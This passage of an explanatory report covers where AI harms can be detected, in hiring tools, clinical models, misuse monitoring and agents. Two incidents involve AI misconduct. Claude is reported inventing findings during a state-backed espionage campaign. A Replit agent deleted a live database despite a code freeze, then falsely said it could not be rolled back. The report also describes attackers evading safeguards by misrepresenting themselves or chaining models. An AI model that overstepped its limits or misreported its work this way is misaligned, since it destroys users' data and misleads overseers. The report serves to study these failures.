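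The vendor therefore stores the data, but its contract gives employers the rights to it, so this is a case of barred access rather than sole possession. Some employers that received subpoenas said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday instead, and the judge encouraged the parties to cooperate.

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused part of the delay. They received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025, but by January they had not subpoenaed any outside party. The judge criticised them in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

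Workday has also tested its tools for bias, but the May 2026 ruling let it withhold the test data because the judge accepted that its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. A year earlier, the plaintiffs had asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data. Workday replied that "no such data exists", according to the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the evidence they would need to judge the tests.

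In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate, and is scheduled to hear Workday's request on March 9, 2027.

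Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people are likely to join such a lawsuit only after employers turn them down. Comparing selection rates by age at the two sets of employers would be more informative. No single employer could do that, so the claim that only a deployer can check for bias does not hold here. The comparison requires records from many deployers, and either the vendor or each employer would have to say when the feature was on.

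In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday may be directly liable as the employers' agent. One plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can infer health conditions from gaps in employment or past medical leave, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The attendance records in Schnurr's example could create the same risk, even if nobody gave the tool data on who had a disability.

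### New York's compulsory audits

New York City tried to make such checks routine with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish the results by sex and by race or ethnicity, including ratios like those in the examples above. The auditor can combine several employers' records, or use test data when there are too few real applicants.

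The law allows for cases where one employer's records aren't enough, but the audits it requires don't have to cover age or disability. An audit could therefore meet every requirement without addressing the age claim against Workday.

Enforcement has also been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and mentions a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement by the state comptroller. The comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the city had found one.

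If an employer has published no audit, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool that the law covers. The employer itself decides whether its recruiters rely on the software enough for the law to apply. It knows how its recruiters work, which the vendor may not, but it also has a reason to conclude that no audit is necessary.

### Finding bias without knowing who belongs to which group

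An employer can compare selection rates only if it knows each applicant's group. Many applicants don't state their ethnicity or disability, and employers may not ask. If only half the applicants in the 30% and 20% example answered, each group of 100 would shrink to 50, and z would fall from 1.6 to about 1.2. The result would also be misleading if the people who declined to answer had different success rates from those who answered. Guessing ethnicity from names or colleges fills some gaps but introduces errors.

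European data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so an employer could, under the ordinary rules for personal data, check for the kind of age bias alleged against Workday.

The EU AI Act originally included an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems and models, and kept the strict-necessity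 condition. A retailer can now use the exception itself, although the law doesn't oblige applicants to disclose anything to it.

The safeguards also restrict passing the sensitive data to other parties, which makes it harder for a vendor to collect enough records from small employers. But the vendor could calculate z without knowing each person's ethnicity if each employer sent only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. The vendor could check each employer and then combine the results. Very small groups would need extra care, because a total of one can reveal who the person is.

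## Clinical tools: accuracy and reliance at one hospital

A hospital can compare a tool's predictions with what happened because it usually finds out within days whether a patient became seriously ill, whereas an employer rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Researchers have repeatedly made this comparison for the Epic Sepsis Model, which tries to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic is both the model provider and the system provider, and the hospitals are deployers.

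The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### The vendor's figure and the hospital's

The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would produce 0.5, and a perfect model would produce 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool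 less accurate than claimed*.

HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarised a study of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the Epic model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. Doctors had often acted already, and the model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

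Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A model can look accurate under Epic's method by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later work in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

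Epic could have found this problem itself. It used the times when clinicians acted to date the onset of sepsis, so it could also have excluded scores produced after clinicians acted. But it could not have learned from its own data how much the results would vary elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

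### Why the same model does better at some hospitals

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained, meaning it is trained on each hospital's own past records. The new version uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, and it outperformed the first version at all four.

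| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its claim was fairly accurate this time. But no hospital could have worked out its threshold from those figures. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

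Patient mix accounts for some of the variation. Suppose a tool catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 7% develop sepsis, it flags 42 patients with sepsis and 93 without, so 31% of its flags are correct. Where only 2% develop sepsis, it flags 12 patients with sepsis and 98 without, so 11% of its flags are correct. In the real study, other differences outweighed this one. Michigan has more sepsis than MetroHealth, but the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's other patients, compared with 4% of MetroHealth's. Wong and colleagues suggest that big referral hospitals have more complicated patients, and that sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

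How much sepsis the model catches also depends on how quickly blood counts are available, which varies between hospitals. During a patient's first hour, the model's score is dependable only with a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour and had no blood count. Wong and colleagues had to exclude these patients, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis at Michigan.

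Even a hospital's own records are an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so it misses any case that nobody treated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which could cause a doubtful case to be counted as sepsis and make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospital adopted the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. Finding the untreated cases would require doctors to read the records one by one.

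Publishing such results doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

A sepsis score can be accurate and still not help patients if staff ignore it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda had built a tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, or red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge. Penda is both the system provider and the deployer. OpenAI, the model provider, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

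Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Outside doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. The error rates below are approximations derived from the published reductions, and they apply to the main study period, which began after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

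| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda could see why, because it also ran the tool silently for clinicians who couldn't see its warnings and logged what they would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings were often not acting on them.

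Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, since Penda had also made the tool faster and revised its instructions during the first month. But the underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, and testing GPT-4o alone would not have shown the drop, because the rate depends on both the clinicians and the tool.

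During the first month, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were not yet reliably visible.

The lower error rates may partly reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the doctors rated the notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance. Patients reported little difference. In the tool group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere is not much of a guide to quality either, since those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to do so than those who had not.

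A second randomised trial at Penda, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 to test whether the tool affected their health. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result was compatible with no effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At this trial's pace, enrolling them would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have changed the model by then.

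### Too little trust and too much

Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual mistake was probably to ignore it or follow only part of it.

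Other experiments have found the opposite problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. Their reactions depended heavily on whether the model's answer came with a supporting citation:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
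| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these differences, they raise the first rate by 43 percentage points and lower the second by 57. They would then help overall only where the model corrects a mistaken doctor at least a third more often than it contradicts one who is right. That ratio depends on the doctors and their cases, so citations could help at one hospital and do harm at another.

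Wrong AI output can still mislead trained and experienced clinicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. Those whose GPT-4o answers contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, accuracy among the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

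A model provider could also test for over-reliance by running experiments like these before selling to a hospital. It would need a few dozen doctors and some invented cases, and it could plant errors, which a hospital could hardly do with real patients. But the provider can't learn this way whether the staff of a particular hospital, six hours into a night shift, trust the tool too much or too little. To find that out, someone has to compare the clinician's first decision, the tool's advice and the final decision on real cases, as Penda did with its unresolved warnings.

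### Four tools in one operation

The problem gets harder when several tools depend on one another. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgery. The first estimates each patient's risk of dying or having major complications. The second suggests anaesthetic doses, with more caution for high-risk patients. The third monitors patients on the ward for signs that they are getting worse, with tighter alarm limits for those the first tool rated high-risk. The fourth uses the third tool's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

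The first vendor then updates its risk score with newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably wouldn't require a new assessment under the EU AI Act. But the anaesthesia and ward tools now receive scores that differ from the ones their vendors tested them with.

Suppose the ward tool sounds an alarm at a pulse of 110 for patients with a risk score above 10%, and at 130 for everyone else. Suppose also that the old score overestimated a 78-year-old woman's risk at 12%, and the new score more accurately puts it at 8%. Her alarm limit rises to 130, so no alarm sounds when her pulse reaches 120 on the second night. The ward tool had been safe for patients like her partly because the old score overestimated their risk. The bed tool may also now suggest moving her out of intensive care sooner.

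Schnurr uses the case to ask who is responsible when no single system has changed substantially but the combination has. Vendors could see some signs of the risk. The first vendor knows that scores for elderly patients have fallen. If the ward tool's vendor receives data from the hospital, it could notice that fewer patients now count as high-risk. But the first vendor may not know that an alarm depends on its score, and the second can't tell whether the drop comes from an update or a change in the patients.

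The hospital is the only party that has all four tools connected. Before installing the update, it could run last month's patients through the old and new scores, feed both sets of results into a copy of the ward tool, and list everyone whose alarm limit changes. This fairly ordinary test would catch the problem, but the hospital would need advance notice from the first vendor, both versions of the score, and a test copy of the ward tool from its vendor. Without these, it might learn of the problem only from a few patients whose decline staff noticed late. Schnurr gives no evidence of how often this happens, but it is another example of the cascades that Neumann and Singh describe.

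### Hospitals that cannot do it alone

Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the sepsis model on its own patients, but note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so. Many have no one to do the analysis. Small hospitals, like small employers, also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a year and its model's true detection rate is 60%, the rate it measures could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

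Like employers, hospitals can pool results without pooling personal records. In the four-site study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data, and they compared only the results. A permanent registry could work the same way if it also reported each hospital separately. Michigan could not judge its threshold from an average AUC of 0.87. Pooling is safer among similar sites. The clinics in the Kenyan trial belonged to one network with shared procedures. Estimates for single clinics were too uncertain to be useful, but 14 of 16 were in the same direction.

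The vendor may be better placed than either a hospital or a registry to do the routine work. Epic's software already records scores, test orders and antibiotics, so with hospitals' permission Epic could calculate each site's accuracy and alert burden every month. Clinical software can also record whether clinicians acted on a warning, as Penda's did. Whether a vendor can do many of the checks that seem to need a hospital therefore depends on permission and cost. The first version of the sepsis model is a reason not to let the vendor define success alone, and a registry or regulator could do that instead. A small hospital could then spend its limited staff time reading a sample of records for sepsis that nobody recognised, which the automatic reports would miss.

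## Misuse: what shows up across accounts and what shows up in one product

Unlike hospital staff using a sepsis score, people who use a language model to commit fraud or break into a network have a reason to hide what they are doing, and they may lie to everyone in the chain. Providers search their traffic for these users and sometimes publish what they find.

### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

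In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

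Each request looked legitimate by itself, and the operators had lied to Claude about who they were. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as they identified them and warning affected organisations.

Only Anthropic had those requests. A target might have found traces of an intruder in its own logs, but it would not have learned from them that the same group was attacking about 30 organisations. The attackers were the customers, so there was no honest deployer in between who might have noticed something.

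Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but people may also have done work that didn't appear in Claude's traffic. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on Claude's reports alone to confirm that an intrusion had succeeded.

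Some outside security researchers doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic said. They had little to check the claim against, because the public report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. But Anthropic shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders may know more.

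### OpenAI and the false fronts

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russians ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranians posed as seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles about international affairs in roughly a dozen outlets.

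The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and those reports were the clearest evidence against them. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes. A search of OpenAI's traffic for propaganda would therefore have missed most of the operation. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians, so a reader of its publications would have found genuine research.

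In their internal reports, the operators took credit for some events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI needed public evidence to separate the true claims from the false ones. The operators wrote, for example, that they had tricked schools in Lima into holding events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of impact, the highest rating it has given.

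OpenAI knew less about who was behind the Iranian campaign. It looked like the work of a commercial firm that runs influence campaigns for clients, but OpenAI couldn't identify the firm. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, so the campaign had been publishing for more than a year before the announcement. Reports of successful detection don't show how many other campaigns a provider has missed.

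OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those of the years before AI, with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, did not dispute OpenAI's findings when NPR interviewed him, but he thought AI had done more than make the Iranian campaign's work easier, because it helped the operators write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. OpenAI could compare the operators' drafts with ChatGPT's versions, but only the outlets' editors could say whether they would have rejected the originals.

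### Whether safety is a property of the model

All three groups got useful work from models trained to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that this kind of failure is mostly unavoidable, because a model usually lacks the information it needs to recognise misuse.

Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the reader needs to open a file. The harm comes from the file, which the model never receives. An ordinary manager could ask for the same email as a fraudster, so a model that decides from the request alone can't refuse the fraudster without also refusing the manager.

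If they are right, no test of a model alone could verify the claim "This model never helps with phishing." Even with every email the model wrote, a tester could not tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a propagandist by summarising real news, to which the propagandist would add misleading context. They conclude that defences belong mainly where people use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

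Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think a provider can reasonably block all nude images, since users would lose much less from a ban on nudes than from a ban on emails.

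Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is partly about how many exceptions there are, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not count biological weapons as one. They argued that information about making pathogens was already online, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology.

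That example is less convincing now than the email example, since Anthropic has warned that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help unavailable elsewhere. A complete recipe for a pandemic virus would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and a provider can test for it before release. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about ordinary biology questions still holds, and Anthropic's wider biology restrictions inevitably affect some legitimate researchers.

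### Why many requests reveal more than one

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept one notable advantage of closed models, that the provider can review an account's past requests. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model. An investigator may have hundreds of requests to examine, and can wait until an actual attack provides evidence of what they were for.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the extra requests help. Suppose an automatic filter flags 5% of an honest customer's requests and 15% of an attacker's, and one customer in 10,000 is an attacker. After a single flagged request, the chance that the customer is an attacker is about 3 in 10,000. Over 200 requests, an honest customer collects about 10 flags and an attacker about 30. If flags occur independently and the provider investigates everyone with 20 or more, it will catch over 98% of attackers and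 investigate about one honest customer in 375.

Out of 100,000 customers, the provider would then have a list of about 280, including 10 attackers. Someone still has to read the conversations to identify the attackers. Anthropic's investigation took ten days even with extensive help from Claude.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because companies disclosed so little. The two disclosures are evidence that it sometimes works, but they don't include a detection rate. Researchers could measure detection rates in the auditing experiments because they knew which models they had tampered with.

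### Harm spread over several models

A provider's records may contain nothing suspicious even when its model has contributed to something harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that two models together can produce harmful results that neither would produce alone, without anyone getting past either model's safeguards. In a test on writing code with deliberate security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

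The gain depended on which models were paired. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 graded the code, no security professionals checked its grades, and newer models have long since replaced all of these. But the study establishes that a model can add to the harm even when its provider could examine every answer it gave and find no violation.

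OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one model, and that such groups may use different models at different points in their work. A provider may still identify a group from the part of the work it can see, as OpenAI did with a Russian group from the group's internal reports. To reconstruct the rest, the provider would need records from other providers or evidence from the websites and social media accounts the group used.

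### One customer account, many people

When a business builds a product on a hosted model, the provider sees requests from that business's account and may not be able to tell the product's users apart.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier calculation sends the same 200 requests through a product that makes 20,000 requests in total. Without the attacker, the provider would expect about 1,000 flags, give or take 30 or so by chance. The attacker's 30 flags, which stood out in a private account, raise this total by only about 20, because 200 ordinary requests would have produced about 10 anyway. The provider can't distinguish an increase that small from chance variation.

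Providers therefore ask developers to send a safety identifier, a fixed code for each user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers to scramble the user's email address or internal account number first, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them.

OpenAI's response depends on whether it has an identifier for the individual user. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly exceeds a high threshold gets error messages and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can delay one person's answers while it runs extra checks, or block only that person. It currently does this for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also says identifiers let it give developers more useful feedback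 about a violation.

The developer may have evidence about a user that the model provider lacks. Suppose OpenAI blocks a user of a tutoring product after repeated questions about toxic gases. The tutoring company may know that he is a chemistry teacher whose school pays for the account, or that he signed up yesterday with a stolen card. OpenAI cannot currently unblock a single identifier, so a mistake about the teacher would be hard to correct. If the block is justified, the tutoring company has to stop him from opening another account, because OpenAI cannot tell that the new user is the same person.

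A provider can't detect some misuse from the requests alone. A shopper might ask a furniture shop's chatbot for a refund on a chair that arrived broken. If she never bought a chair, only the shop's order records will show it. The shop can also see whether she made the same claim last month under another name but with the same delivery address.

Identifiers have to pass through every firm in the chain. Vercel, which hosts web applications, lets developers attach them to requests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, as its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, warns that all requests without an identifier reach the model's provider under one identity. One person's violation can then get the whole account blocked. If the software firm behind the furniture shop's chatbot served 500 shops without passing on identifiers,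 a single shopper could interrupt the service for all 500.

The provider also relies on the developer to be honest and careful in making sure each identifier belongs to one person. Someone who uses two companies' products may have two unrelated identifiers. The model provider would then see two users with a modest number of flags each, and neither company would know about the flags from the other's product.

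### What hosts and model makers keep

Looking for patterns across requests requires storing them. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required this for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

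Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to Fable 5.2, with a minimum of 30 days. Which company holds the records depends on where the customer buys access.

| Route to the model | Usual retention of prompts and replies | Where the records are |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, directly from Anthropic | At least 30 days | With Anthropic |
| Fable 5.2, through Amazon Bedrock | At least 30 days | Within AWS |
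| Fable 5.2, through Google Cloud | At least 30 days | Within Google Cloud |
| OpenAI's models, on standard terms | Up to 30 days | With OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models, with zero retention | None by OpenAI | With the customer, if it keeps any |
| Downloaded weights | Up to whoever runs the model | With whoever runs the model |

AWS doesn't pass Bedrock customers' content on to Anthropic, so even Anthropic can't see activity across all the accounts that use its models. If the espionage group had worked partly through Anthropic and partly through two cloud companies, each of the three would have seen only some of the requests. The companies could share warnings about a suspicious customer without sharing every conversation, so contracts and privacy commitments cause most of this gap.

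### Zero-retention contracts

Many banks, hospitals and law firms don't want a provider to keep their prompts. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and replies, but approved customers can have their content left out. Under its zero-retention contracts, OpenAI stores neither prompts nor replies once it has processed a request. It makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

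OpenAI's automatic checks still run under these contracts, but they have judged each interaction separately, which in the earlier calculation would leave the provider with single flags and no way to add them up. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and previews a remedy, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems examine related interactions together while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

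OpenAI announced its zero-retention safety system in August 2026, when Anthropic was requiring 30 days' data retention from business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. In September, Anthropic announced a service, developed with more than 100 customers, that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Until the service is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's filters still check that traffic as it arrives.

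Anthropic's service leaves more of the work to the customer than OpenAI's does. Its alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so a regulated firm now has to find staff to deal with them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If the alert is about a suspected rogue employee at a bank, the bank is probably the right recipient, because it can find out in minutes whether the person works on its security team and had permission to test a system. An alert is useless if the customer has nobody to read it or is itself the wrongdoer. In the second case, OpenAI's limited signal would at least give an outsider a reason to act.

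The two disclosures don't suggest that any of the three groups was an approved business customer of this kind, and a state-sponsored group would first have to pass as one. A campaign spread across several customers is a harder problem. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that single interactions can hide, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how the new system would connect customers whose records are stored separately under different keys.

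### When nobody is watching the traffic

When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, the provider receives none of their requests. But many businesses use open-weight models through a host, which does receive them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover the cloud company in the furniture shop's chain, but it would do little about a criminal group with its own servers.

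For such a group, the evidence appears only where the output is used. The Iranian campaign's articles went to editors, who could have asked the supposed journalists to prove who they were. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since removed their author pages. Another posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where the rules forbid impersonation but staff don't review posts before publication. If the Iranians had polished the articles with a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had no accounts to ban, but the editors would have had the same chance of catching them.

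## Agents: actions that are wrong only in their setting

An agent is a system in which a model uses tools to act over many steps with little supervision. Misuse investigators look for people who mean harm, but an agent can do damage that nobody wanted. Programmers routinely delete test databases, but the same command is a disaster if the database holds a company's live customer records. Two incidents, one involving a customer of the software company Replit and the other inside Anthropic, help show what someone must know to tell a routine action from a harmful one.

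### A deleted database

People use Replit to build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a tech investor, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. After nine days of working with the agent, he told it to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). When he returned to the project, the agent had deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

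The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. He tried, and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The agent said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, but this account of its motives deserves no more trust than its answer about the rollback. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth.

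Lemkin was the deployer and Replit was the system provider. Because Replit ran both the agent and the database, it could in principle have compared the order to freeze with the command that followed. The maker of the underlying model could at most have seen the conversation and the command, so it could not have checked whether a working backup existed.

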